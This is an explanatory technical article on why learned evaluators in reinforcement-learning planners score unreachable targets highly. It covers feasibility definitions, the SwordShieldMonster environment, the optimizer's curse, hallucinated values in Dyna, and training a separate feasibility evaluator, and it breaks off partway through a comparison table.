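# Learned evaluators that endorse infeasible targets proposed by planners

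## Planners, targets and what makes a target infeasible

A planning agent is a computer program, such as a chess program or some robot controllers, that chooses its actions by predicting what they might lead to. Many planning agents split the work between two learned components, a generator and an evaluator. The generator proposes targets, which are situations to bring about. A target can be the final goal, a subgoal on the way to it, or the situation one moment from now. The evaluator scores each target, and the agent acts on the targets with the best scores or learns from them. A generator that has learned from examples will sometimes propose an infeasible target, one the agent cannot reach, and nothing guarantees that the evaluator will give it a low score. An evaluator *endorses* a target when it scores the target highly enough for the agent to use it. When an evaluator endorses an infeasible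 target, the agent pursues a situation it cannot reach or learns from an event that cannot happen.

Much of the vocabulary for this failure comes from Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They call this agent design "target-assisted planning", the impossible proposals "hallucinations", and the resulting behavior "delusional". Their remedy draws on accounts of how the human brain forms beliefs with one system and checks them with another, which is why the terms are psychiatric. Understanding the failure itself requires only a little reinforcement learning theory.

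### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent takes an *action* in the current *state* of the world, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is often zero. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, a key in the agent's pocket is part of the state even if the room looks the same without it. An episode runs from a starting state until the agent enters a terminal one. The agent acts according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

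The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, usually with a discount, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every further step of delay. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a navigation task with a reward of 1 on arrival. The agent benefits from arriving sooner only if rewards are discounted, because each wasted step then reduces the value of that reward.

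A *value function* V assigns to each state the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Agents use this recursion to learn V. After each step, they move their estimate for the previous state towards the reward they received plus γ times their current estimate for the new state. Because each estimate depends on other estimates, an error about one state spreads back to the states that lead to it. In problems too large for a table, the value function is a neural network, which returns a number for every input of the right shape, even if the input depicts something that cannot occur.

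### Planning now and planning in the background

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. It is a generator when the agent uses its predictions as targets one step away. Other generators skip the intermediate steps and produce a distant state as a candidate subgoal.

Agents use these models at two different times. A decision-time planner uses its model when it has to act. MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, searches a tree of predicted futures before each move. LEAP composes a chain of subgoals leading to the final goal and has a lower-level policy pursue the first one. Skipper, from Zhao's earlier work, generates a set of candidate states, connects them and the current state in a graph, and picks the route with the highest estimated value. In these agents, an infeasible target immediately produces a bad decision.

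A background planner trains on transitions predicted by its model. The classic example is Dyna, a 1991 framework that takes a state the agent has visited, predicts the next state, and updates the value function as though the agent had experienced the transition. The agent never tries to reach the predicted state, so an infeasible prediction won't show up as the agent pursuing an impossible target. Instead, the error distorts the value function and affects behaviour later, possibly in an ordinary situation. Zhao and colleagues warn that values learned from hallucinated states can catastrophically destabilize such an agent.

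The cross-entropy method (CEM), which recurs throughout this literature, searches among plans that are too numerous to list. It samples many candidates at random, scores them, keeps the best, samples a new batch near those, and repeats. LEAP uses CEM to find chains of subgoals. In the version that Zhao and colleagues ran, each round held 512 candidate chains of at most three subgoals, and the search lasted ten rounds, so each plan was chosen from about five thousand scored chains. CEM is good at finding plans with high scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. LEAP is also fragile because one impossible link makes the whole chain impossible, and the agent has no spare subgoals to fall back on, whereas Skipper has a graph of candidates.

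Hindsight relabeling turns failed attempts into useful training data. An agent that is learning to reach goals misses most of them, and it learns little from those misses about how to succeed. The training procedure therefore takes a stored stretch of experience, picks a state that the agent did reach, and trains as if that state had been the goal. If the agent set out for the door but reached the window, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach the window. This technique made goal-reaching agents learn from far less experience. However, the substitute goals are states that the agent has visited (in the usual versions, during the same episode), so training never covers a target that no agent could visit.

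### Feasibility within τ steps

"Infeasible" needs an exact meaning, and Zhao and colleagues supply one. A target g stands for a state or a set of states, and comes with a test that returns 1 when the current state belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent starts in state s and follows a policy π. Let D be the first step at which the test returns 1, with D infinite if that never happens. Since the world and the policy may both involve chance, D can differ from one attempt to the next. Let τ (tau) be the number of steps that the agent may spend on the attempt. The feasibility of g within τ steps is the probability that D is at most τ:

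p(D ≤ τ) = p(D = 1) + p(D = 2) + … + p(D = τ)

The target is τ-feasible if this probability is above zero and τ-infeasible if it is zero.

So whether a target is feasible depends on the starting state and the policy as well as the target itself. The answer may change if the agent starts somewhere else, or if it is trained further, because a better policy can reach places that a worse one never does. Feasibility doesn't depend on the evaluator, which can only estimate it, well or badly.

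Calling a target feasible whenever the probability of reaching it is above zero sets a very low bar. A target that the agent reaches once in a million attempts qualifies, though a planner should not rely on it. In a grid world where every move has a certain outcome and the policy is fixed, the probability is either 0 or 1, so the low bar makes no difference. In other settings, a practical agent needs a higher cut-off, and Zhao and colleagues use 5 per cent when they add a feasibility check to Dyna.

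### What an attempt is worth

How good is it to aim at g? Their answer is a short formula. Let m be the step at which the attempt ends, either because the agent has arrived or because its time is up, so that m is the smaller of D and τ. Then the worth of the attempt is

U = r + γ^m · V(s_m)

Here r is the discounted reward that the agent collects on the way, s_m is the state in which the attempt ends, and V(s_m) is the value of carrying on from there. (Where chance plays a part, the planner wants the average of U over possible attempts.)

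When a planner evaluates a target g, the state where the attempt will end, s_m, is not yet known. The planner does have g, so the obvious choice is to use V(g) in place of V(s_m). If g is a single state and the agent reaches it in time, the substitution is exact, because s_m and g are the same state. If g is infeasible, s_m is never g, and the planner assigns the attempt the value of a target the agent will not reach. This substitution causes the delusional plans that Zhao and colleagues describe. It also does some harm, though less, when the agent reaches a valuable target only some of the time, because V(g) is then used for the failures as well as the successes.

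How much harm an infeasible target does depends on the discount applied to its value, V(g). A planner that set the arrival time at infinity would multiply V(g) by zero, and the target would add nothing to the score, however high its value. The target can mislead only if the planner also treats arrival as likely and reasonably soon. Zhao and colleagues find that existing agents make this error in two ways. Dyna, MuZero and Dreamer (which trains on trajectories predicted by its own world model) do not estimate feasibility and use whatever the model produces. LEAP and Skipper do estimate something like a distance or a discount to each target, but the estimates are often wrong for infeasible targets.

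In Dyna, the same error can occur in a single step. The agent updates the value of s towards r + γ·V(ŝ), where ŝ is the predicted next state. If ŝ cannot follow s, the update still includes V(ŝ) in the value of s, and further updates pass the error to the states that lead to s.

### SwordShieldMonster

Studying the error requires knowing which targets are infeasible, and most test environments do not provide that information. Zhao and colleagues therefore built SwordShieldMonster, a small environment that does. It has few enough states to list, so dynamic programming can compute the true arrival times by applying the value recursion to a complete table of states.

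The agent sees the whole board from above and moves one square at a time in four directions. Lava covers some squares at random, more of them at higher difficulty, and stepping into it ends the episode. A sword lies on one square and a shield on another. The agent picks up either item by stepping onto its square and can never put it down. It earns the game's only reward by reaching a monster elsewhere on the board with both items. Reaching the monster without both ends the episode with no reward. Every board has a safe route to success. Most of the experiments use 12 by 12 boards, and some use 8 by 8.

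The states fall into four classes according to what the agent carries. Zhao and colleagues write each class as a pair, sword first: ⟨0,0⟩ for empty hands, ⟨1,0⟩ for the sword alone, ⟨0,1⟩ for the shield alone and ⟨1,1⟩ for both. The thesis lists the only possible transitions between classes: from ⟨0,0⟩ to ⟨1,0⟩ or ⟨0,1⟩, and from either of these to ⟨1,1⟩. The agent therefore cannot return to an earlier class or get from ⟨1,0⟩ to ⟨0,1⟩.

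In an invented example, the agent has just stepped onto the sword's square, so it is in class ⟨1,0⟩. The monster is 3 steps away, and the shield is 12 steps away in the other direction. The path from the shield to the monster leads back past the sword's old square and is 15 steps long. The agent has τ = 20 steps for each target. γ is 0.95, so a reward of 1 that is n steps ahead counts as 0.95ⁿ.

**A reachable target (G.0).** G.0 covers states that some policy can reach from the current state, given unlimited time. Suppose the generator proposes the shield's square, with both items in hand. The agent needs 12 steps to get there and another 15 to win, so the attempt is worth 0.95^12 × 0.95^15, or 0.25. Because the agent will reach the target, the planner can safely use the target's value. A G.0 target can still be infeasible under a deadline. With τ = 10, the shield's square would remain G.0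 but be infeasible, because the agent needs 12 steps to reach it.

**A valid state that is unreachable from the current one (G.2).** Now suppose that the generator proposes a different target, in which the agent is one square to the side of the sword, holding the shield, with the sword still on the ground. This is a valid state of the game, and an agent that had fetched the shield first might well pass through it. That agent would then need only 4 more steps to win, one to the sword and three to the monster. The state's value is therefore 0.95^4, or about 0.81, and a well-trained value function will estimate this correctly. But the actual agent already holds the sword and lacks the shield, so it cannot reach this state even though it can stand on the same square.

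If the planner's distance estimate depends on squares but not on what the agent carries, it will place the target one step away, giving a score of 0.95 × 0.81, or 0.77. That is three times the score of the feasible walk to the shield, so the planner selects it. The agent steps across, still in class ⟨1,0⟩, and the test for arrival returns 0. If the agent stays there until its 20 steps run out, it is still 28 steps from victory, and the attempt has been worth 0.95^20 × 0.95^28, or 0.09. If it then plans again with the same estimates, it may well choose the same target.

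A state can also be out of reach before the agent has done anything. In training, Zhao and colleagues let episodes begin from any non-terminal state, so some begin with the sword already in hand, and all of ⟨0,0⟩ and ⟨0,1⟩ is then unreachable from the first move. Whether a state is G.2 depends on the agent's present position, and the same state is G.0 from elsewhere. G.2 states exist only where some steps are irreversible. A companion environment, RandDistShift, has nothing to pick up, only lava to avoid on the way to a goal. Every non-terminal state there is reachable from every other, so none is G.2. Zhao and colleagues say that closed-off states arise only in special environments. That may hold among the usual benchmark mazes, but it is harder to believe of the world outside them, where people do irreversible things like cutting wood and burning fuel.

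**No state at all (G.1).** The generator may also produce a picture that corresponds to no state in the game. Zhao and colleagues give two examples, a board with no agent and a board that looks normal except that lava surrounds the agent. No policy can reach either one from any starting point. The value function's estimate for the closed-off state beside the sword was correct, but no estimate can be correct for a board with no agent, because nothing can follow from a state that does not exist. The network still outputs a number, and if that number happens to be 0.9 and the estimated distance is two steps, the target scores 0.81, higher than both of the others.

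When Zhao and colleagues trained a generator for Skipper on SwordShieldMonster, around 3 per cent of its proposals were not states of the game and around 5 per cent were closed-off states. These figures come from one generator in one grid world and would differ elsewhere. Even small shares matter when a planner takes the best-scored of many candidates, because a single infeasible candidate can be chosen if the evaluator overrates it.

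### Targets that are sets

Generators often propose a set of states rather than a single state, such as "somewhere near this square". A set is infeasible only if every one of its members is. This is because D is defined as the first step at which the agent enters any part of the set, so on any given attempt the set's arrival time is the smallest of its members' arrival times. A member that the agent can never reach has an infinite arrival time, which cannot be the smallest unless all the others are infinite too. Zhao and colleagues state as a theorem that removing all the G.1 and G.2 states from a target does not change its feasibility within τ steps, whatever the policy.

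The result is useful in practice because agents usually store a target as a list of numbers that no one can translate into a definite list of states. Such a code might match any number of impossible pictures as well as real states. By the theorem, the impossible pictures don't affect whether the target is feasible. In two of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues widened each target in this way, from a single state to a set of up to five, by counting the agent as having arrived when it came within one step of the proposed state.

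Impossible states in a feasible target set can still cause the same substitution error when the planner estimates the set's value. On the invented board, for example, the target could be the square beside the sword with either the shield in hand and the sword on the ground, or the sword in hand and no shield. The agent can reach the second state in one step, so the target is feasible and any correct check will pass it. But that state's value is 0.95^28, about 0.24, and a planner that scores the whole set by the impossible first state will assign it 0.81.

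### Three different errors

When an agent pursues something it cannot have, or something it should not want, the mistake may sit in any of three places.

An infeasible target may be a wrong *prediction*, where the generator or world model has produced a situation that cannot follow from the present one, like the board with no agent on it. If the evaluator gives the target no chance of being reached, the agent has wasted only the computation used to propose and reject it.

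The error may be a wrong *feasibility estimate*. The planner estimated that the closed-off state was one step away, when the true distance was infinite. Zhao and colleagues label these errors to match the targets. In E.1 the evaluator rates an impossible picture as reachable, and in E.2 it rates a closed-off state as reachable. E.0 is the opposite mistake, where the evaluator rates a reachable state as out of reach. E.0 can also cause harm, because an agent that has ruled out the shield's square must choose among the remaining targets, which may be worse, and some of them impossible.

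Or it may be a wrong *judgment of worth*. Suppose the value function overrates the square next to the monster for an agent that carries only the sword. The agent correctly predicts that it can reach the square, gets there, takes one more step and loses. The target was feasible and the predicted arrival time was right, so even a perfect feasibility check would not have stopped the agent. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for agents that competently pursue the wrong thing, and Zhao treats it as a form of delusional planning. The connection is loose when the wrong thing is reachable, because the target is then feasible.

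A planner's final score is usually not enough to tell which of these has occurred, because it multiplies the factors together. The closed-off state's score of 0.77 combined a correct value of 0.81 with a false distance of one step, but a correct distance and an inflated value could have produced the same number. In SwordShieldMonster, an experimenter can tell which happened by looking up the true arrival time in a table. No such table exists for a robot arm working from camera images, so the experimenter sees only that the score is high and that the arm never reaches the target.

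## Why a learned evaluator scores unreachable targets highly

Researchers largely agree on why learned evaluators score infeasible targets highly, though they disagree about how to stop agents from pursuing them. Evaluators learn from targets that agents reached, so their scores for other targets are close to arbitrary. Planners search for the highest-scoring target, so they tend to find targets whose scores are too high. Some agents then train further estimates on those scores, which copies the error into their values for real states. The estimates also become less reliable as the goal gets further away.

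### Training on targets that the agent reached

A feasibility evaluator learns from pairs of a state and a target to predict the number of steps from the state to the target. When hindsight relabeling takes the target from a later moment in the same episode, that number is always finite because the agent did reach the target. These pairs never include an unreachable target, so training on them does not penalize a network for treating every target as reachable.

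The network in the sword-and-shield example could learn the false distance because two neighbouring squares are usually about one step apart in records of real play. It can therefore fit most of the data by measuring the distance between squares and ignoring what the agent carries. This method gives the wrong distance when the agent holds only the sword in the first state and only the shield in the second, but no episode contains such a pair because the agent cannot put anything down. Training therefore never corrects the estimate that the target is one step away.

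Zhao and colleagues argue that scaling up training does not fix this kind of error. Another million pairs from the same source would contain no more examples of the missing kind than the first million did, though which pairs are missing depends on the relabeling strategy.

Value functions have the same gap. An agent corrects its value for a state by visiting it and seeing what follows, and it can't visit a board that has no agent on it. The network's output for that board depends on its starting weights and on how it extrapolates from the boards in its training data. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call such values hallucinated. They also use the word for the values of some reachable states that the agent visits too rarely to correct much.

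Erin Talvitie described an early form of the problem in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), which concerns world models rather than evaluators. A world model trains on real states. To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as its next input, and that input may be unlike anything in the training data. The errors compound until the predicted states no longer resemble any state that could occur.

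Talvitie's remedy was to train the model on its own imperfect predictions as well. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a training procedure that runs the same actions in the environment and in the model. The model learns to predict the real next state from its own imagined current state, so it can recover from earlier mistakes. Zhao and colleagues credit the 2014 paper with identifying the mismatch they find in evaluators, where the planner uses every target the generator can produce but training covers only targets the agent has experienced.

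The mismatch explains why the scores are unreliable, but not why they are high. A network can score unfamiliar input too low as easily as too high. If a planner picked its target at random, it would seldom pick an infeasible one, and the score would make no difference.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

When someone picks the highest-scoring of many options and the scores contain errors, the winner is likely to be one whose score is too high. On average it will turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are right on average across all the options. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The effect is stronger when some scores are noisier than others, because the options with the noisiest scores are most likely to get an extreme score.

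The following numbers are invented for illustration. A generator proposes 100 targets, of which 92 are reachable and 8 are not, which is close to the share that Zhao and colleagues measured for Skipper's generator. The evaluator gives both groups an average score of 0.5. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the reachable targets, which resemble its training data, and 0.4 for the unreachable ones. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the errors are independent.

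Let m be the best score among the reachable targets. The probability that at least one of n unreachable targets beats it is

1 − Φ((m − 0.5) / 0.4)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. The best of 92 reachable targets typically scores about 0.75, which is two and a half of their standard deviations above the average. For an unreachable target, 0.75 is only 0.62 standard deviations above the average. Each of the eight has a 27 per cent chance of exceeding it, so the chance that all eight fall short is 0.73⁸, or about 8 per cent. After averaging over the possible values of m, an unreachable target wins 91 per cent of the time. Its winning score averages about 1.1, more than double what the evaluator gives a typical target.

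A wider search makes this worse. In the table, only the number of candidates changes, while the share of unreachable targets stays at 8 per cent.

| Candidates | Unreachable candidates | Chance that an unreachable target wins |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 53% |
| 50 | 4 | 74% |
| 100 | 8 | 91% |
| 200 | 16 | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, the best reachable score rises from about 0.69 to 0.77, while the best unreachable score rises from about 0.73 to 1.21. The extra candidates mostly give the noisy group more chances at an extreme score. LEAP scores about five thousand chains of subgoals per plan, and under these assumptions an unreachable candidate would almost certainly win at that number. A real evaluator makes similar errors on similar targets rather than independent ones, which slows the growth. But the cross-entropy method samples each new batch around the previous winners,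 which concentrates the search where the evaluator scores targets too highly. Only experiments can show how quickly a real planner gets worse as it searches longer.

The effect in the table depends on the difference in noise between the scores of reachable and unreachable targets. If both had a standard deviation of 0.1, an unreachable target would win 8 per cent of the time, however many candidates there were. With 100 candidates, an unreachable target wins 60 per cent of the time when the standard deviation for unreachable targets is 0.2, and 83 per cent when it is 0.3.

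An evaluator that has learned something about feasibility can still fail. Suppose it scores unreachable targets at 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, and the standard deviation is still 0.4. An unreachable target then gets the highest score about two times in three. Even if the average is zero, which is the right score for a target that contributes nothing, an unreachable target gets the highest score more than one time in five. The evaluator has to score nearly every unreachable target low to prevent this, and a low average does not ensure that.

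Similar selection happens during training. In Q-learning, which many of these agents use, the agent estimates a value for each action in each state. It updates an action's value towards the reward plus γ times the value of the highest-scored action in the next state. Every update therefore picks the highest of several noisy estimates and uses it to update another.

### How the value of an imaginary state spreads

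Bootstrapping, which means training one estimate on another, is how a false value spreads from a state that cannot occur to states that can. Dyna is especially prone to this because it trains on predicted states. *Chasing Hallucinated Value*, a master's thesis by Jafferjee (2020), proposed this as an explanation for why Dyna agents fail when their world models are imperfect. Aminmansour and colleagues developed the idea. Their "hallucinated value hypothesis" is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones harms an agent's learning.

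A model can predict imaginary states even when it has learned exactly what it was trained to do. Jafferjee's models are trained to minimize squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible next states. If a ball may bounce to the left or right of a post, the average position is inside the post. Such models are popular because they are easier to learn than models of the full range of outcomes.

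The main test environment, Borderworld, is a grid with the goal at its centre and a border of squares that the agent can never enter. Almost everywhere on the grid, a move west takes the agent one square west. A neural network will probably extend this pattern to squares beside the border and predict that the agent ends up on a border square.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the value function starts at 1 for every state. When the model predicts a step into the border, the agent updates the value of that step towards 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If the goal is 20 steps away, heading for it is worth less than 0.4, so the agent prefers the border. Further updates spread the error inwards, so a square one step from the edge gets a value of about 0.90. When the agent tries to enter the border, it stays where it is and earns nothing, which lowers its estimate a little. But because it never enters the border square,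 real experience cannot lower the 1 stored there, and the next planning update raises the estimate again.

Aminmansour and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing versions of Dyna that differ in which states they update. Some use a forward model, which predicts the next state. They update a real state's value towards the predicted state's value, so the error can enter the real state's value. Others use a backward model, which predicts a state that the agent might have come from, and they update the predicted state's value towards the real state's value.

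Only some versions of a backward model protect the agent. One safe version takes a single step back. Another goes back several steps, but updates each imagined state using the predicted rewards along the way and the value of the real state where the chain began. The unsafe version also goes back several steps, but updates each state from the one immediately after it. Its path can lead from a real square back into the border and out again to another real square, which then gets its value from the border. Three of the five versions compared could update real states towards imaginary ones.

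For the Borderworld test, the researchers added false transitions into and within the border to an otherwise perfect model. They set all the starting values to 1 to make the border look attractive. Each version ran for 250,000 steps on a 42 by 42 grid, and the results are averages of 30 runs. The reward curves of the three exposed versions rose slightly and then flattened, while the two protected versions collected far more reward. After 100,000 steps, the exposed versions had high values for reachable squares near the border. The only reward is in the centre, so those values must have come from the border. Agents that came near the border kept trying to walk into it.

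This shows that the mechanism can ruin an agent under conditions arranged to produce it. The researchers then used learned models and random starting values on three standard test problems: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Catcher (catching falling objects) and Puddleworld (crossing a grid with puddles). All three exposed versions learned worse than Q-learning without planning in Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of the three beat it in Cartpole.

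The benchmark results are weaker evidence, because nobody counted how many predicted states were unreachable. The protected version that goes back several steps did well on all three problems, but it also passes rewards back faster, which helps whether or not any states are unreachable. The single-step version was meant to separate the two effects. It did well in Cartpole and Catcher but worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, where Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that it passed rewards back too slowly. At least in Puddleworld, then, much of the several-step version's advantage may come from its speed.

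A model that keeps learning can correct a falsely high value, because the value draws the agent to the place where the model is wrong and the model then receives the data it lacked. A falsely low value can persist because it keeps the agent away, so the model never gets that data. When the researchers updated the models every 32 steps during the task, the exposed versions still generally did worse than the several-step backward one, though the gap narrowed in Cartpole.

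The experiments in this earlier work contain no oracle, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as showing the benefit of having an oracle, a source that is always right, reject bad updates. Some versions discard simulated sequences, but only because their actions differ from those the agent currently prefers, never because a state is unreachable. The protected versions can still use imaginary states, but they prevent the values of those states from affecting the values of real ones. Their success supports the same diagnosis, but it does not show whether rejecting bad updates would solve the problem.

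### Error that grows with distance

Bootstrapping can make values inaccurate even when every state is real. The value of a state 100 steps from the goal depends on a chain of estimates for the states in between, and each can add error. Transitive RL, a recent method, shortens the chain by combining estimates for two shorter stretches. Discounting also shrinks the differences in value between states far from the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95, moving one step closer raises the value by about 0.03 at a distance of ten steps and 0.0003 at a hundred, so a small error can hide the difference.

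Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the problem on a line. They take the model from earlier work on HIQL, an agent that learns from recorded data and has one policy to propose subgoals and another to pursue them. The agent is in state s, the goal g lies T steps to the right, and each step costs 1. With no discounting, the true value is −|s − g|. The learned value is

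V̂(s, g) = −|s − g| · (1 + σz)

where z is a random draw from the standard bell curve and σ sets the amount of noise. The typical error is therefore a fixed proportion of the distance. This is an assumption, chosen because errors in practice tend to grow with distance.

To choose a direction, the agent compares the state on its right, T − 1 steps from the goal, with the state on its left, T + 1 steps away. The true values differ by 2 at every distance. The errors have standard deviations of σ(T − 1) and σ(T + 1), so if they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2 · √(T² + 1). The agent goes the wrong way when the noise outweighs the true difference of 2, which has probability

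Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

With σ at 0.1, the agent goes the wrong way 8 per cent of the time at a distance of 10 steps, 39 per cent at 50 and 44 per cent at 100, approaching the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

Subgoals reduce the problem. If the agent compares a subgoal k steps to the right with one k steps to the left, the true difference grows to 2k, and the formula above holds with T/k in place of T. For a goal 100 steps away and subgoals 10 steps away, the agent picks the wrong subgoal 8 per cent of the time. It also steps away from its chosen subgoal 8 per cent of the time. Two mistakes cancel out, so it moves in the wrong direction about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent without subgoals. But if the goal is 1,000 steps away and the subgoals are still 10 steps away, the agent moves in the wrong direction 45 per cent of the time, nearly always because it picked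 the wrong subgoal.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent should not use values to choose subgoals. They train a generator on recorded trajectories to produce states that the agent reached k steps later. The generator learns to do this both with and without the final goal as an input, and the difference between the two versions steers its proposals towards the goal. Values still guide the individual steps towards each subgoal. In the model on the line, this improves on HIQL exactly when the generator proposes the wrong direction less often than a comparison of noisy values would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may also get worse with distance, or where recorded data are sparse. They report better results than earlier methods on various simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, especially in large mazes.

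Every state on the line is reachable, so the model explains poor choices among feasible targets, not why infeasible ones score highly. The optimizer's curse connects it to infeasible targets. If scores for distant targets have larger errors, distant targets will be selected too often, including any that the agent cannot reach in the time it has. The closest direct evidence is a picture from a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. A version of HIQL often placed subgoals across obstacles or got stuck, while the new generator's subgoals followed the corridors. The picture shows only one maze, without a count of either outcome.

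Taking subgoals from recorded episodes does not guarantee that they are feasible either. Zhao and colleagues also trained Skipper's generator mostly on states from later in the same episode, and it still proposed some infeasible targets. An agent that stops scoring its subgoals no longer picks them because of scoring errors, but it also can't use scores to reject bad ones.

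## The case for a separately trained feasibility evaluator

Zhao and colleagues propose leaving the generator unchanged and rejecting infeasible targets after it produces them. A small added network estimates whether the agent can reach each target, and the agent discards those the network rates as unreachable. Zhao and colleagues assume that a learned generator will always propose some infeasible targets, however much work goes into it. They argue that case-by-case repairs have limited benefit and are too specific to apply to planning agents in general.

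The obvious objection is that the new network is also a learned evaluator, and existing learned evaluators already misjudge feasibility. LEAP and Skipper estimate how far away their targets are, yet they still pursue infeasible ones. Zhao and colleagues accept this objection. A check that misjudges feasibility would be useless, so most of their method concerns how to train the evaluator.

*Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) kept the existing estimators in Skipper and LEAP and changed only their training data, and both agents improved. The 2025 version moves the same training into an add-on network, which learns from the agent's recorded experience and the generator's proposals without altering the agent or the generator. The add-on matters most for planners like Dyna and MuZero, which have no feasibility estimate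 to retrain. For Skipper and LEAP, the 2024 results mainly support improving the training data, and they leave open whether those agents need a second network.

### Learning distances without an arrival

An evaluator can learn distances by counting the steps between two moments in a recorded episode, but that count exists only if the agent arrived. Zhao and colleagues use a rule that doesn't need one. It takes a single recorded step, from state s to state s′, pairs it with any target g, and updates the estimate D(s, g) of the number of steps from s to g:

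D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is set to 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and to infinity if the episode ends at s′ with the target unmet. This is the value recursion from reinforcement learning, except that it adds 1 per step instead of a reward. The estimate assumes that the agent follows its current policy from s′ onwards, so the network can also learn from steps recorded under older policies.

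For a reachable target, the estimate of zero at the target determines all the other estimates. A state one step away gets 1 + 0 = 1, a state two steps away gets 2, and so on.

If a target g is unreachable from s, it is also unreachable from every state the agent could get to from s, so no update in this group of states uses the zero assigned to reaching g. Each update either adds 1 to the estimate for another state in the group or uses infinity because the episode ended elsewhere. If the lowest estimate in the group is m, every estimate is at least m + 1 after one round of updates and at least m + n after n rounds. The estimates keep rising without anyone having to label the target as infeasible.

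In the sword-and-shield example, the agent holds the sword, and the target is the neighbouring square with the shield in hand and the sword still on the ground. Every step leaves the agent holding the sword, so no update for this target contains a zero. The false distance of one step rises to two, then three, and so on, but the rule can only correct pairs that appear in training.

### One histogram for every deadline

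When the world or the policy involves chance, a single number describes the arrival time poorly. The evaluator therefore outputs a histogram, using C51, an existing design for predicting the distribution of future rewards. In the experiments, the histogram has 16 bins. The first 15 hold the probabilities of arriving in exactly 1, 2, and so on up to 15 steps, and the last holds the probability of taking 16 or more steps, including never arriving.

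The learning rule moves the histogram for s′ one bin to the right and trains the histogram for s to match it. If s′ satisfies the target, all the probability goes into the first bin. If the episode ends elsewhere, it all goes into the last. With an unreachable target, no probability ever enters the first bin, so exact updates would empty one bin per round, starting with the first, until all the probability was in the last. A neural network moves only part of the way at each update, so it takes longer.

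For any deadline τ below 16, the feasibility is the sum of the bins up to τ. Suppose the histogram for some target has 10 per cent in the third bin, 30 per cent in the fourth, 20 per cent in the fifth and 40 per cent in the last. The probability of arriving is then 10 per cent within three steps, 40 per cent within four, and 60 per cent for any deadline from five to fifteen steps.

The same histogram gives the discount that Skipper needs for planning, which is the average of γ^t over the bins instead of the average of t. With γ at 0.95 and the last bin counted as zero, the average discount here is about 0.48.

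The planner has to treat the last bin as "never". Suppose the evaluator has learned to put the closed-off state beside the sword entirely in the last bin. If the planner counted that bin as 16 steps, the target would score 0.95^16 × 0.81, or about 0.36. The feasible walk to the shield scores only 0.25, so the planner would still choose the infeasible target, even though the evaluator had learned all it could. For Skipper, Zhao and colleagues specify that an infeasible target should get an expected discount of zero, which removes any connection to it from the current state.

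Because the evaluator treats the last bin as "never", it can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from one that doesn't exist. On a 12 by 12 board, opposite corners are 22 steps apart even without lava in the way. Skipper can partly work around this by reaching distant candidates through nearer ones. A planner that proposed only one distant target at a time couldn't do this and would need a longer histogram.

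Dyna uses only the first bin, because the world model's target is always the next state. For every batch of real transitions, the agent generates a simulated batch of the same size. If the evaluator estimates less than a 5 per cent chance that a predicted state is one step away, the agent sets the error for that update to zero, so the predicted state has no effect on the value function.

This threshold is lenient. In a world where each move has only one possible outcome, a perfect evaluator would make the same decisions with a threshold of 50 per cent. A low threshold lets more infeasible states through but rejects fewer real ones. When outcomes depend on chance, it can also cause the evaluator to reject rare disasters that are real. Suppose an action earns 1 in 97 per cent of cases and loses 100 in the other 3 per cent. Its average reward is about −2. If the evaluator estimates these probabilities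 correctly, the agent will discard every simulated disaster, and its simulated updates will put the action's value at 1. Real experience would still include the disasters and lower this value, but the simulated updates would keep raising it.

### Where the training pairs come from

The learning rule helps only if the training data contain the right pairs of states and targets. Zhao and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the target for a recorded step. FUTURE and EPISODE are standard forms of hindsight relabeling, and the other two were added to expose the evaluator to infeasible targets.

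FUTURE takes a later state from the same episode, so it never supplies an unreachable target. EPISODE takes any state from the same episode, including earlier ones, so it supplies some unreachable targets, such as a moment before the agent picked up the sword. But it still doesn't supply the pair from the sword-and-shield example, where the agent has only the sword and the target has only the shield.

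PERTASK takes a state from any stored episode on the same board. If the agent fetched the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, PERTASK can supply the missing pair by combining a step from the first with a state from the second. It also supplies pairs whose states are far apart. Episodes are often short, especially when lava ends them early, so FUTURE and EPISODE provide few examples of distant targets.

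GENERATE takes a new target from the generator each time the training procedure draws a recorded step. It is the only one of the four that can train the evaluator on a board with no agent. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Talvitie's 2014 remedy of training a world model on its own imperfect predictions.

The table shows which errors each strategy should reduce, for reachable targets (E.0), impossible ones (E.1) and closed-off ones (E.2).

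| Strategy | Source of the target | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE | Later in the same episode | E.0 for nearby targets | E.1, E.2, distant E.0 |
| EPISODE | Anywhere in the same episode | E.0 for nearby targets | E.1, most E.2, distant E.0 |
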